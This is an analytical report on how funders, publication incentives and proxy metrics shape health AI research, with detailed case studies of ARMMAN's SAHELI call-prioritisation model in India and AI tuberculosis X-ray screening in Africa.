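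The pressure to publish is better documented. Participants told Majumdar and colleagues that computer science departments reward a high number of papers, while a useful project can take months of engineering that leads to none. A PhD student who spends those months in the field sees others publish three papers a year. One researcher used to "smuggle" field projects into papers about methods and spent a lot of effort on technical improvements that weren't really useful. One of the study's own authors had added trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers. This pressure favours problems that need a new algorithm over those that need a working stock list, even if the funder has no preference.

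These interviews are good evidence that the pressure exists, but they can't show how often it changes the choice of problem. The participants had all published in the field, so the interviews leave out people who gave up on it, and few participants worked in poorer countries.

*Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, which covers medicine in general, finds that papers on diseases of the poor appear in leading journals at least as often as other papers, contrary to the common belief that these journals turn them away. In middle-income countries, however, papers written without foreign partners got fewer citations if they were about diseases of poorer countries. In low-income countries, such papers got more. A scientist in India or Brazil whose promotion depends on citations therefore has a reason, independent of any foundation, to study rich countries' diseases. In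 upper-middle-income countries, rich countries' diseases made up 19% of the disease burden and 30% of the papers.

Industry, which pays for most health research, probably also has some effect. The same paper compares the interests of 23 large drug companies with those of the field as a whole. The two groups spread their attention across diseases in much the same way, although public researchers were expected to fill the gaps that companies leave. Companies may be setting the agenda for public science, or both may be responding to the same patients in rich countries. Technology companies can change direction even faster than drug companies. One participant in the 2025 interviews had an industry partner that turned to generative AI after ChatGPT came out and lost interest in their joint project.

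Several of these causes can operate at once, and some are easier to change than others. If publishing is the main problem, a university could do more about it than a foundation.

### Outbreak alerts as near-random shocks

Most of the studies above show only that research and disease burden are correlated. To get closer to establishing cause and effect, Zhou and colleagues used the World Health Organization's outbreak alerts, which are public notices that a disease has appeared in a particular place. Their collection has more than 3,000 alerts dating back to 1996.

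Researchers plan their work months or years ahead and can't know when an outbreak will occur. The date of an alert is therefore close to random from their point of view. If papers on the disease increase soon afterwards, compared with diseases and places that had no alert, the alert is a plausible cause. The calculation goes like this:

1. Work out how many papers on the disease to expect in each year, based on the comparison group.
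2. Take the average difference between actual and expected papers over, say, the three years before the alert.
3. Do the same for the three years after it.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

Suppose the number of papers on cholera in one country was 2, 0 and 1 above expectation in the three years before an alert, and 5, 7 and 6 above it in the three years after. The average rises from 1 to 6, so the alert is associated with five extra papers a year. If the number was already climbing steadily before the alert, something else probably caused the increase.

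The team found that research rose quickly after alerts and stayed higher. The response was much stronger in the 2010s than in the 1990s. It was largest for new and famous threats such as Ebola, Zika and COVID-19, and smaller and shorter for malaria and diarrhoeal diseases. This shows that scientists can change subject when they have a reason to, which makes it harder to excuse years of neglect by saying that research changes slowly. It also suggests that they respond to alarm as well as to burden, since malaria kills people every year but gets little news coverage.

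The method can't separate the effect of need from the effect of funding, because funders read the alerts too. According to Georgia Tech, respiratory infections' share of the global burden doubled between 2019 and 2021, and their share of research rose from 3% to at least 12%. Emergency grants were appearing at the same time. An outbreak moves a disease into the top left of the table, where either need or funding could explain the research. Alerts are not perfectly random either, since a country with good laboratories is more likely both to detect an outbreak and to publish on it.

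To isolate the influence of funders, you would want the opposite kind of shock, one that changes the money but not the need. The closure of USAID in 2025 comes close. American money had supported 41% of sub-Saharan Africa's research on sexually transmitted diseases and 25% of its research on respiratory infections and tuberculosis. Schmallenbach and colleagues simulated a lasting withdrawal and found that it could undo nearly half of the improvement of the past twenty years.

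For health AI, someone could list the teams that had USAID money in 2024, find similar teams that did not, and compare what the two groups are working on in 2027. If the first group has moved to problems the remaining funders favour while the second has carried on as before, datasets or journals would be unlikely to explain the difference. USAID's closure has probably also made some health needs worse, but the test would still work, because a team that abandons tuberculosis just as tuberculosis gets worse is clearly not following need.

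### Why burden is not the same as need

All these comparisons use disease burden as a stand-in for need, and most of the researchers who made them say it is an imperfect one. In *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, the philosopher Victoria Wang (2026) examines the rule that each disease should get research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%, so the rule would give the two groups almost equal budgets. Many people would object, because malaria and tuberculosis kill and back pain does not, and because it seems fairer to help the worst off first.

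Another difficulty is that some diseases cause great suffering but nobody has a promising idea about them, so extra money would achieve little. Wang separates this problem of tractability from cost, since research may be feasible and still cost too much for the health it would bring.

Sometimes a treatment already exists but doesn't reach everyone, so more biomedical research is not the answer. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* gives the example of complications in childbirth. Confraria and Wang make a similar point about newborn babies. Conditions in the first weeks of life caused about 10% of the world's DALYs in 2010 but were the subject of less than 1% of medical research, a ratio below 0.1. Even so, better hospitals might save more babies than more research would. A low ratio is therefore a reason to ask what is missing, which may be nurses rather than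 research.

The tables classify lost health by disease, so they mostly leave out underlying causes such as poverty or bad housing. Wang argues that this steers money towards biomedical research and away from public health.

The figures are also estimates, and they can be very uncertain where few deaths are registered and analysts have to fill the gaps with statistical models. Von Philipsborn and colleagues calculated that people in LMICs lose 75 times as much health per head to malaria and neglected tropical diseases as people in rich countries, with a plausible range from 26 to 224. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, at the University of Washington, maintains the most widely used set of estimates, and the Gates Foundation has long been one of its main funders. Critics who use these estimates to judge the foundation's priorities are therefore relying on data that it helped to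 fund, though this is no reason to think that anyone has distorted them.

One alternative is to compare research with what local experts asked for. *Funding and COVID-19 research in Africa* (Antonio, Alobo and colleagues, 2023) compares COVID-19 projects with priorities that African researchers had drawn up for African conditions. By July 2022, only 786 of about 18,000 projects worldwide involved an African country, and few of them addressed these priorities. The most popular priority was the use of technology in the pandemic response. No project in the database studied how to care for severely ill patients in hospitals with little or no intensive care, although this was one of the priorities. Only nine of the 75 funders were based in Africa, but two of the three that supported the most projects were the national research agencies of Morocco and South Africa, so foreign funding can't fully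 explain the gaps.

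## From a health need to the number a model predicts

A team can work on a problem that local people consider a priority and still choose the wrong thing for its model to predict. SAHELI, a system that selects which mothers an Indian non-profit's staff should phone, is a good case to examine in detail because its developers have published several field trials, a survey of mothers' health and an ethnography of the people who make the calls.

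### Women who stopped listening

ARMMAN, based in Mumbai, runs a free service called mMitra that sends recorded health messages to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers. The messages last a minute or two and arrive every week until the baby is one. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90% of the women live below the international poverty line and about 22% drop out within three months. Others stay enrolled but stop listening. *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program* (Taneja and Tambe, 2022) puts the share who gradually disengage at about 40%.

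ARMMAN had good reason to worry about this. Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues (2023) report in *Public Health Calls for/with AI* that a three-year randomised trial had found that the messages improved babies' birth weight, feeding and immunisation. ARMMAN also tried to win women back with text messages, but live calls from a health worker had the greatest effect. These calls were also the most expensive, and ARMMAN could not phone everyone.

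Milind Tambe, who directs AI for social good at Google DeepMind, says in *How AI is revolutionising maternal health* (Dixit, 2025) that the partnership began in a Mumbai Starbucks, where ARMMAN's founder, Aparna Hegde, described the drop-offs to him. So ARMMAN raised the problem, and Google decided whether to fund work on it. At a Google workshop, non-profits paired with academics developed project ideas, and Google's experts chose among their proposals. Google supported six projects in 2020, including one in which ARMMAN and researchers at IIT Madras, an Indian university, would predict which expectant mothers were likely to drop out of health programmes. The following year Google.org gave another $530,000, which ARMMAN (2021) linked to a goal of reaching 300,000 women and children that year.

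ARMMAN supplied the most important definition of success. It counts a woman as "engaged" in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, about half the average message length. There is no published evidence that Google pressed for this definition. ARMMAN has good reason to care whether women listen, and the phone system records this automatically.

### From predicting dropout to choosing whom to call

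The first model predicted which women would stop listening. In *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues (2021) analysed the call records of more than 300,000 women and reported that acting on the predictions raised engagement metrics by 61% in a pilot. But there can be far more women at high risk than staff have time to call, and the predictions don't show which of them a call would help.

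The team therefore switched to a "restless multi-armed bandit", a method for sharing out a limited resource week after week. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each woman is an "arm", and phoning her is like pulling it. The arms are "restless" because women start and stop listening whether or not anyone phones them. The model has these parts:

1. Each week a woman is in one of two states, engaged or not engaged.
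2. A health worker either calls her that week or does not.
3. Each combination of state and action has a transition probability, which is the chance that she will be engaged the following week. There are four for each woman.
4. The system earns 1 point for every woman who is engaged in a week and 0 for every woman who is not. It aims for the highest total over time, with later weeks counting for slightly less.
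5. Staff can make at most K calls a week.

Working out the best possible plan for thousands of women is computationally out of reach, so the team used a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. Imagine that the planner gets a bonus, λ, for each week it leaves a woman alone. Her Whittle index is the smallest bonus that makes leaving her alone as good as calling her:

W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

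Here, s is the woman's current state, and Q is the total reward the planner can expect after each action, including any bonuses. The more good a call would do, the larger the bonus has to be. Each week the system ranks the women by this index, and staff phone the top K.

Take two invented women, Asha and Rekha, who have both stopped listening. A call would raise Asha's chance of listening next week from 0.1 to 0.4, and Rekha's from 0.6 to 0.9. The gain is 0.3 for both. But once Asha is listening, she has a 0.9 chance of carrying on the next week, while Rekha comes and goes and has a 0.7 chance. If calls do little for women who are already listening, and later weeks count in full, the index for a woman who isn't listening works out as:

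gain from the call ÷ (1 − (chance of carrying on − chance of returning without a call))

On average, a call to Asha adds 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 1.5 weeks of listening, and a call to Rekha adds 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 0.33 weeks. Rekha's gain is smaller because she would probably have come back soon without the call.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a woman who has just enrolled. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), the team sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how they behaved when nobody phoned them, and pooled the records within each cluster. A second model then assigned each new woman to a cluster using her registration details, such as her age, education and income, and who owned the phone.

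### What the calls did for listening

Mate and colleagues tested the system in 2021 on 23,003 women, divided at random into three groups of almost equal size. All the women kept getting the recorded messages. The first group got no extra calls. In the second, staff phoned women in order of enrolment, a "round-robin" method that needs no AI. In the third, staff phoned the women the bandit model selected. Staff made about 225 calls a week to each of these last two groups for seven weeks, enough to reach about 20% of the women in each.

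The researchers measured success by "engagement drops". They subtracted the number of women engaged each week from the number engaged at the start of the study, then added up the differences.

| Comparison | Reduction in engagement drops | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Model against no extra calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Round-robin against no extra calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Model against round-robin | 28.3% | 0.098 |

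A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that the model's calls worked better than no calls, and weaker evidence that the model worked better than a simple list. The model's calls, roughly 1,575 of them, prevented 622 of 1,944 drops, or one extra week of listening for every two and a half calls.

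The p-values were themselves open to question. Whether a woman gets a call depends on how she ranks against the other women, so the women's results are not independent, although standard tests assume they are. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) developed a method that accounts for this dependence. Their re-analysis of a later trial using this method confirmed that trial's conclusions.

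The later trial, with 9,000 women, tested a new way of training the model called decision-focused learning. The older approach trains the model to predict probabilities as accurately as possible, then uses them to choose whom to call. Decision-focused learning trains the model directly on how much listening its choices would produce, even if its probabilities become less accurate. It reduced engagement drops by 31% compared with no calls, while the older approach reduced them by 10%. The older approach had done much better in 2021, although staff could then call a far smaller share of the women.

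ARMMAN began using SAHELI in April 2022, with a budget of 1,000 calls a week. In *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care*, Verma, Singh and colleagues followed 5,000 women for three months and compared them with a similar group that got no calls. They reported a 46.4% gain in "content exposure", which is the extra listening time as a share of the drop in listening in the comparison group. The gain comes to about 12 seconds per woman over the three months, or 39 seconds for the quarter who had listened least beforehand. Both figures are correct, but a funder who saw only the percentage would probably imagine a larger gain.

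### When the best call for listening is not the best call for health

The bandit gives one point for each engaged woman, which is fine if every woman benefits equally from listening. But suppose a health worker has time for one more call and must choose between two women, A and B. B would benefit more from listening, perhaps because she has high blood pressure and lives far from a hospital, but a call is less likely to get her listening again.

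| | Rise in chance of listening after a call | Complications averted per 1,000 women engaged | Complications averted per 1,000 calls to women like her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Woman B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The last column is the product of the other two. Ranking by engagement picks A, since 0.3 is more than 0.1, but ranking by expected health gain picks B, since 0.5 is more than 0.3. A more accurate model would not fix this mismatch, because the listening figures are already exact. Decision-focused learning would not fix it either, because it improves only decisions about listening.

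It would be easy to include this difference in the calculation. If the system gave 5 points for each week that B is engaged and 1 for each week that A is, B's index would become five times larger and she would go to the top of the list. Finding the right number of points is much harder. ARMMAN asks women about their age, number of children and stage of pregnancy when they register, but the researchers don't list medical history among the details collected. Serious complications are also rare, so estimating how many of them a message prevents for different kinds of women would take an enormous trial.

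Nobody has measured how often the two rankings differ for real mothers. They may match fairly often. Taneja and Tambe found that the model tended to prioritise women with lower incomes and no formal education, who plausibly benefit more from the messages.

### Did the calls improve health?

SAHELI had been in use for two years when *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) pointed out that no earlier work had linked AI-scheduled calls to better health. The study found encouraging but inconclusive trends. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues later reported a larger study in *Beyond Listenership* (2025).

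The researchers took 34,453 women who had enrolled over three months and randomly split each month's group in half. In one half, staff phoned the women the model picked. In the other, the model picked women in the same way but nobody phoned them, so the researchers could compare women who got a call with women who would have got one. Months later, interviewers who did not know which half a woman was in asked about her health and her baby's.

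Listening fell by 8.5% among the women on the uncalled list and rose by 3.6% among those who got calls. Dasgupta and colleagues also highlight three answers from the survey, for women who enrolled in the first two months:

| Survey item | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
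| Score on the baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Google's public account, *Making every call count* (Tambe and Taneja), describes women as 22% more likely to take iron and 28% more likely to take calcium. These are relative increases. In absolute terms, about five or six more women in every hundred took each supplement, and most women in both groups took neither.

This is evidence that the calls may change behaviour, but it is fragile. The researchers compared answers to 22 questions, and the other 19 showed no clear difference. With that many comparisons, one p-value is likely to fall below 0.05 by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value of about 0.002 or lower, and none of the results meets that threshold. Women who enrolled in the third month showed no significant benefit. The researchers say this is because those women were already listening more.

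The comparison may also make the calls look more effective than they were. Staff tried to phone 4,495 women, and only the 3,469 who answered were eligible for the survey. The uncalled group was not filtered in this way, so it included women who would not have answered. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching women with similar Whittle indices, but women who answer the phone may differ in ways the index does not measure.

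The birth-weight result is the strongest statistically and the hardest to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a sign that mothers were keeping track of their babies' health, but 99% of women in both groups said they knew the weight. The scoring key for the follow-up question counts "2.5" or "more than 2.5" as correct, and 2.5 kilograms is the usual threshold for low birth weight, so a mother who accurately reported a smaller baby would apparently have got no credit. The higher score might therefore reflect chance or heavier babies, and heavier babies would be a better result than the one published.

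This study also cannot settle the choice between A and B, because it compared the model's calls only with no calls at all. It had no round-robin group and no group in which staff phoned the women with the most to gain medically. If the calls did improve health, some or all of the improvement may be due to the health workers rather than the ranking.

### Whose phone and whose evening

Ismail and colleagues' ethnography covers what happens between the model's list and a woman answering the phone. Over six weeks between July and September 2022, the researchers did 24 interviews, two focus groups and about 90 hours of observation in Mumbai, at ARMMAN's call centre, in government hospitals and on home visits. The paper gives both organisations pseudonyms, but one of its authors worked at Google and another at ARMMAN, and Google provided some of the funding. These ties gave the team unusually good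 access, and perhaps some reason to be gentle. The researchers accompanied staff on visits to three mothers but did not interview any, reasoning that mothers never dealt with the AI directly.

The women who listened least were often the hardest to reach, because their numbers had changed, they had run out of credit, or a husband had the phone. Staff agreed that the programme needed to reach them, but so many calls went unanswered that the callers became discouraged. "Today, none of my calls are connecting!" one said. As a compromise, the model left out women who had never answered a call, on the assumption that their numbers no longer worked. That was probably true of many of them, but a poor woman whose husband takes the only phone to work would look the same in the data.

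Even the data on poverty were unreliable. When registering women, most hospital supervisors estimated income from the husband's job, or from impressions such as the kind of phone the family had, rather than asking about it. ARMMAN later changed the registration form to ask for the husband's occupation instead of income.

Timing also made it hard to reach the women. One team leader estimated that husbands picked up about 40% of the calls. Evenings were generally best because the phone was more likely to be at home, but call-centre staff worked fixed hours. Many women also moved to their parents' home around the ninth month of pregnancy and left the phone behind, or avoided using it because of roaming charges. In the bandit model, a call uses one unit of the weekly budget, whoever makes it and whenever it happens. In practice, a call could take three attempts on different days, a negotiation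 with a husband about when he would be home, and a form afterwards.

Much of this work fell to nine hospital supervisors, whose main job was registering women for the programme. They typically called from home in the evening, after a day at the hospital. More people answered their calls than the call centre's, probably because the supervisors had often met the women and could vary when they called. The model selected only which women to call, but who calls them and when may matter as much.

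Some of the most valuable calls did not increase engagement. One supervisor reached a man whose wife had died in childbirth and who was still getting the recorded messages because the phone number was his. She listened while he cried. When staff found that a woman had miscarried, they stopped her messages. The programme's managers considered these calls important, but if a model's reward is based on listening to the messages, a call that rightly stops them adds nothing to that reward.

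People in the project judged success differently. One programme officer wanted to know how many women the system had kept from dropping out. ARMMAN also tracked how many calls people answered, and callers cared about what happened on the call. Early results for two updated models showed a smaller lead over the round-robin than the 2021 trial had. Ismail and colleagues suggest, though they don't have the data to show it, that the newer models may have been choosing more marginalised women, in which case the result could be better despite the disappointing engagement figure.

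Engagement across the whole programme had risen since ARMMAN introduced the AI, but the model may not have caused all of the increase. While setting it up, ARMMAN discovered that many registered phone numbers did not work, and started asking women to confirm theirs with a missed call when they enrolled, which required no machine learning.

### How a reporting metric becomes a target

Engagement, as ARMMAN defined it, became the model's reward and then the trials' measure of success. The numbers that funders ask for can shape models and trials in the same way. Google's *Progress from a year of AI for Social Good*, an update on the projects from ARMMAN's round, reports mostly numbers of people and percentages of accuracy. ARMMAN is scaling up to 300,000 women and then a million. A project on health workers' record-keeping has "over 90 percent accuracy", and one on conflict between people and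 wildlife has over 80%.

None of these figures is dishonest, but a team under pressure can improve each of them without improving anyone's health:

| Metric | How a team could raise it | What might get worse |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | Enrol more people and do less for each | Help for those who take several attempts to reach |
| Clinics equipped | Start with clinics that have power, internet and spare staff | Service in the clinics that most need help |
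| Accuracy | Predict something easier, or leave out the awkward cases | Usefulness for the decision that staff have to make |

"Reached" is the loosest of these terms. Verma and colleagues say that SAHELI had benefited more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in the summer of 2025. At 1,000 calls a week, staff could have made about 170,000 calls in that time. Unless the number of weekly calls rose a great deal, the total must include many women whom the system ranked but nobody phoned. The total is also well short of the million that the team had expected by the end of 2023. A funder that pays for reach would encourage ARMMAN to enrol more women, but with a fixed number of callers, each woman would then be less likely to get a call.

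Counting clinics has a similar weakness. Horizon1000, for example, could reach its target of 1,000 clinics with software that staff open only once, unless the programme also measures use and results.

Accuracy can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. If 22% of women drop out, a model that predicts nobody will is 78% accurate but useless. Verma and colleagues concluded from their own trials that a slightly less accurate model is more valuable if it leads to better decisions. A funder that scores proposals on accuracy would have preferred their older, more accurate model.

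Targets can also drift further from health as a project grows. Google's researchers have since worked with ARMMAN on Kilkari, a government programme that has reached more than 60 million women and children. Dixit reports that Kilkari had no detailed demographic data, so the team used the one thing it could observe, when women answered the phone. The new model chooses the time of each call. In a pilot with about 17,500 participants in the state of Odisha, it raised pickup rates by up to 12% in certain time slots, according to Tambe and Taneja. Picking up is a step further from health than listening for 30 seconds. The change makes practical sense, but it resembles the chain of proxies that Passi and Barocas saw at the car-finance company, where the goal kept changing to fit the available data.

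Funders have sound reasons for using such numbers. They are available quickly. The 2021 trial had its engagement results after seven weeks, while the health study's calls ran from February to April 2024 and interviews with mothers were still under way in October. They are also cheap to collect. Phone logs cost almost nothing, whereas a study that began with 34,453 women ended with 1,551 survey responses. Such numbers also let funders compare different kinds of projects. Google was supporting work on maternal health, wildlife and children's books in the same round, and no health outcome applies to all three. Finally, an outsider can check a count of clinics more easily than a general claim that health has improved.

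### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy for health is good enough if it leads to roughly the same decisions as measuring health directly would. Engagement would be good enough for ARMMAN if listening helped all the women about equally, or if the women who respond best to a call were also those who gain most from the messages. A proxy needs more checking the more steps there are between it and the patient. Medicine use in the Sierra Leone trial was a fairly safe proxy because it is so close to treatment.

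As a quick and easy first check, a team could ask a few midwives to give each type of woman a rough weight, from 1 to 5, for how much the messages matter to her. The team could then rerun last month's list with those weights in place of the single point. If 50 of the 1,000 names change, the choice of target hardly matters, but if 400 change, the team should choose the target with the midwives rather than leave it to the software. Repeating this with other midwives would show whether the answer depends on whom the team asked.

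Other checks take longer:

- **Does raising the proxy improve health?** Women who listen may be healthier simply because they were more careful to begin with. Only an experiment that changes how much women listen, and then measures health, can separate the two.
- **Does the model beat a simple rule on health as well as on the proxy?** This needs a round-robin group in the health survey, which SAHELI's did not have.
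- **What happens to the people the model leaves out?** Staff could phone a random sample of the women with "dead" numbers, at different times of day, and see who answers.
- **Which good results does the target count as failures?** Callers will usually know. At ARMMAN they could have named the miscarriages at once.
- **Does the link survive once people are working towards the target?** If callers came under pressure to raise engagement, they could simply ask women to leave the phone on for 31 seconds.

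The last check needs repeating for as long as the system is in use. It also helps to write down beforehand what result would lead the team to change the target, because the funder may already have announced the original target by the time the results arrive.

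## What gets built and what remains when the grant ends

SAHELI's developers ran several field trials and surveyed mothers about their health. Most machine learning for health in Africa has had far less testing. Abdi, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, found that most of the AI studies developed a model or measured its accuracy, and few checked whether patients were better off.

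### What the reviews found

In one of the more detailed counts, *Data science and artificial intelligence for maternal, newborn and child health*, Akuze, Otieno and colleagues (2025) searched for African studies up to December 2023 and kept 52 of the 11,320 records they found. Eight were about illness in children, six were about deaths around the time of birth, and five estimated how far along a pregnancy was. Only three dealt with health coverage and the delivery of services, the category closest to the pharmacist's empty shelves in the invented district. Only one study took its data from a government programme, which was short-term.

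In the review by Akuze and colleagues, 13 studies (25%) had a first author from the United States and 12 had one from Ethiopia. The reviewers say that African authors did not lead most of the work, but in their table half of the first authors (26) are in six African countries.

The American and Ethiopian groups differed more in their data and funding. Nine of the 13 American-led studies used data from research projects, and eight reported funding. Eleven of the 12 Ethiopian-led studies used the Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview households in many countries, and only three reported funding. The numbers are small, but they fit a simple explanation. A researcher without a grant has to pick a problem that existing data cover, and a household survey doesn't show which clinics have run out of tablets. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) notes that USAID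 had paid for these surveys since 1984. USAID may therefore have influenced what Ethiopian researchers studied without inviting them to apply for funding.

*Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis management in Africa* (Chaoui, Koulali and colleagues, 2026) lists AI projects in seven countries. Projects in three of them detect tuberculosis, mostly from X-rays, and projects in two others forecast case numbers. The table below gives examples of the main kinds of health tool and shows how far researchers have tested each one.

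| Kind of tool | Example | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis | Accuracy in five African studies; no patient outcomes |
| Diagnosis | Software that finds malaria in smartphone images of blood samples | Accuracy only; no reported evaluation in African clinics |
| Decision support | AI Consult, a language model that advises clinicians in Kenya | 39,849 visits to 15 clinics; doctors judged that there were 16% fewer diagnostic errors; no patient outcomes |
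| Risk prediction | Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals that a patient is deteriorating | An outside audit using 2,874 hospital records |
| Supply | Sierra Leone's system for dividing up medicines | A trial in five districts; medicine consumption as a proxy for access |

Much simpler tools often have better evidence. In a randomised trial in Ethiopia that Abdi and colleagues describe, 83% of children whose mothers got text-message reminders were fully vaccinated, compared with 71% of the others. Uganda's mTrac, which lets about 4,400 health facilities report by text message, was aimed at the pharmacist's problem and used no machine learning. Over 18 months, the share of facilities without the main malaria medicine fell from 25% to 14%, though the study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

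Developers may also favour some kinds of AI over others. In the podcast episode *PATH's Bilal Mateen on the measurement problem stalling healthcare AI* (2025), Bilal Mateen of PATH describes a Kenyan tool that digitises laboratory documents and cut processing time from 90 days to one. He says vendors keep offering him software that advises clinicians instead.

A review of publications can cover only the problems that somebody chose to work on. Ismail and Kumar (2021), in *AI in Global Health*, analysed the uses of AI that researchers and organisations were proposing for frontline health, who was involved and how far they engaged with local conditions. They also drew on three years of fieldwork in Delhi, with women health workers and women from marginalised communities, to work out what such systems would need to take into account. The fieldwork comes from one city, but it offers a view of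 health workers' needs that isn't limited to what developers have already built.

Critics of health AI don't have much field evidence either. *Between the hype and harm* (Tapera and Mgutshini, 2026) reviewed work on whether AI helps or excludes marginalised people in sub-Saharan Africa. Four of its 23 sources were empirical studies.

### The case for tuberculosis X-ray software

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is the best argument for letting funders choose the problem. The disease killed 1.23 million people in 2024 and made 10.7 million ill, according to Health Policy Watch (2025). It is curable, but somebody has to find the people who have it. *How AI Is Accelerating the Fight Against an Ancient Killer* (Sands, 2025) reports that each untreated person can infect up to 15 others in a year. A van can take an X-ray machine to a village, but finding someone to read the images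 is harder, because some places have only one radiologist per million people, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026). The software scores each image in seconds, and staff send anyone who scores above a chosen threshold for a laboratory test.

Companies such as Delft Imaging and DeepTek supply the software, with a good deal of outside help. European public money is paying for a project that combines Delft's product with a blood test, according to Global Health EDCTP3 (2026), the research partnership behind it. The World Health Organization first recommended AI for screening adults in 2021, and six products have since met its standards, according to the Global Health Technologies Coalition. The Global Fund then paid for much of the roll-out. Sands, who heads it, puts its spending at more than $193 million between 2021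 and 2025, in over 20 countries. (At Davos he gave $170 million over four years, so he was probably counting a different period.)

The funders' priority matched local need for several reasons. Tuberculosis is common in many countries where radiologists are scarce, and image models are good at reading X-rays. Because the disease spreads, rich countries also gain from controlling it, and the Global Fund exists partly to fight it. Work on a disease that lacked even one of these advantages would probably have started more slowly, however much harm the disease did.

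Sands points out that health workers identified 8.2 million people with tuberculosis in 2023, up from 7.1 million in 2019, while the number who went undiagnosed fell from 3.2 million to 2.7 million. He credits a range of innovations, and these totals don't separate out the software's contribution.

Its accuracy is easier to assess. Abdi and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of five African studies in which health teams went out looking for cases. The software flagged 87% of the people who had tuberculosis and cleared 74% of those who did not. Suppose a van screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease:

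- The software flags 87 of the 100 people with tuberculosis and misses 13.
- It also flags 26% of the other 9,900, which is 2,574 people.
- The district therefore needs 2,661 laboratory tests to find 87 patients, or about 31 tests for each.

That is a lot of tests, but testing everyone would have taken 10,000. The numbers are uncertain because all five studies had a high risk of bias and the share of healthy people cleared could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%. The van would need about 4,500 tests at 55% and fewer than 800 at 93%. The researchers could not assess accuracy separately in people with HIV, who are an important group in many African countries.

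A programme can raise the software's threshold to use fewer tests, but it will then miss more patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review, concludes that the software's value depends on the threshold, on how the software fits into clinical work and on whether laboratories can confirm the results.

### What the software did not fix

The software needs an X-ray machine to work. In 2025 the global health organisation Unitaid and the Clinton Health Access Initiative negotiated a lower price for a 5-kilogram, battery-powered system, as the initiative announced in *Unitaid and partners cut cost of portable AI-compatible X-ray device* (2025).

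Laboratory testing is still a serious gap. According to WHO (2025), only eight of the 30 countries with the most tuberculosis had rapid tests at more than half of their diagnostic sites in 2024, the same eight as the year before. The Global Fund's *New Rapid TB Testing to Reach 13 Countries* (2026) describes plans to address this with a molecular test that health workers can run close to the patient.

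Treatment looks better, at least for people who get it, with a success rate of 88% (UN News, 2025). But this rate covers people who started treatment, so it would leave out the woman in the invented district whose clinic had no tablets. The world had $5.9 billion for tuberculosis in 2024, far below the target of $22 billion a year by 2027 (UN News, 2025).

Despite these gaps, the software can still be worth using, and a shortage of tests strengthens the case for it. In guidance issued after the aid cuts, the Global Fund (2026) told countries to limit mass chest screening of the general population, but suggested using X-rays with AI reading to stretch supplies of test cartridges.

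### When the money stops

Many licences that tuberculosis programmes bought have expired. Donors have meanwhile cut their funding, and the Clinton Health Access Initiative says many programmes face renewal or warranty costs that their countries' budgets cannot cover. It does not name any programme that has stopped, so this is evidence of a widespread threat but not of particular closures.

The initiative and Unitaid responded by negotiating an annual fee of $2,500 to $2,850 for each X-ray unit, down from $7,000 to $12,000. A country with 100 units would pay at most $285,000 a year instead of at least $700,000. Some earlier buyers had permanent licences, which the Stop TB Partnership offered for $5,000 or $16,700, depending on the product, with one year of support. After that year, somebody still has to pay for support.

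Either way, the health ministry gets a bill that the original grant did not cover. The Global Fund can help less than before, because its country grants for 2026–2028 total $10.78 billion, the lowest since the 2020 funding cycle, according to Devex.

A screening tool that works also strains a tight budget, because it finds more patients and the ministry has to pay for their tests and tablets. In PATH's pilot with Penda Health in Kenya, by contrast, a language model helped clinicians avoid inappropriate prescriptions. This saved patients and insurers money, which gives them a reason to pay for such a tool once the grant ends. The X-ray software may be dropped first, even if it does far more for health.

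Abdi and colleagues found that the programmes that reached national scale in Africa were led by governments and fitted into existing information systems. Most of them used text messages, not AI. Examples include MomConnect, which sends messages to mothers in South Africa, and Uganda's mTrac, though donors still pay for mTrac's messages. Rwanda's RapidSMS, which community health workers use for reporting, also reached national scale, but it increased the use of maternal and child health services only where clinics received additional support.

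Some projects end without a clear success or failure. SAHELI finished in the summer of 2025, although its researchers had gone on to work with ARMMAN on a government programme. Most of the 14 AI for social good projects in the 2024 interviews never reached users.

Many tools have no public record of what happened to them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite an inventory of 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America, used in health, education, policing and other fields. The researchers who compiled it could not find out whether most of the algorithms were still in use. This makes it hard to say what share of health AI projects survive their grants, and the tools that people write about are probably the ones that did best.

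### Paying for the rails

Mateen argues that the future of African health AI depends as much on boring infrastructure as on bold investment. He thinks part of the trouble is that funders leave out the foundations that tools need, and in Gavi's *Future-proofing AI in health* he urges them to pay for these as well as for the tools.

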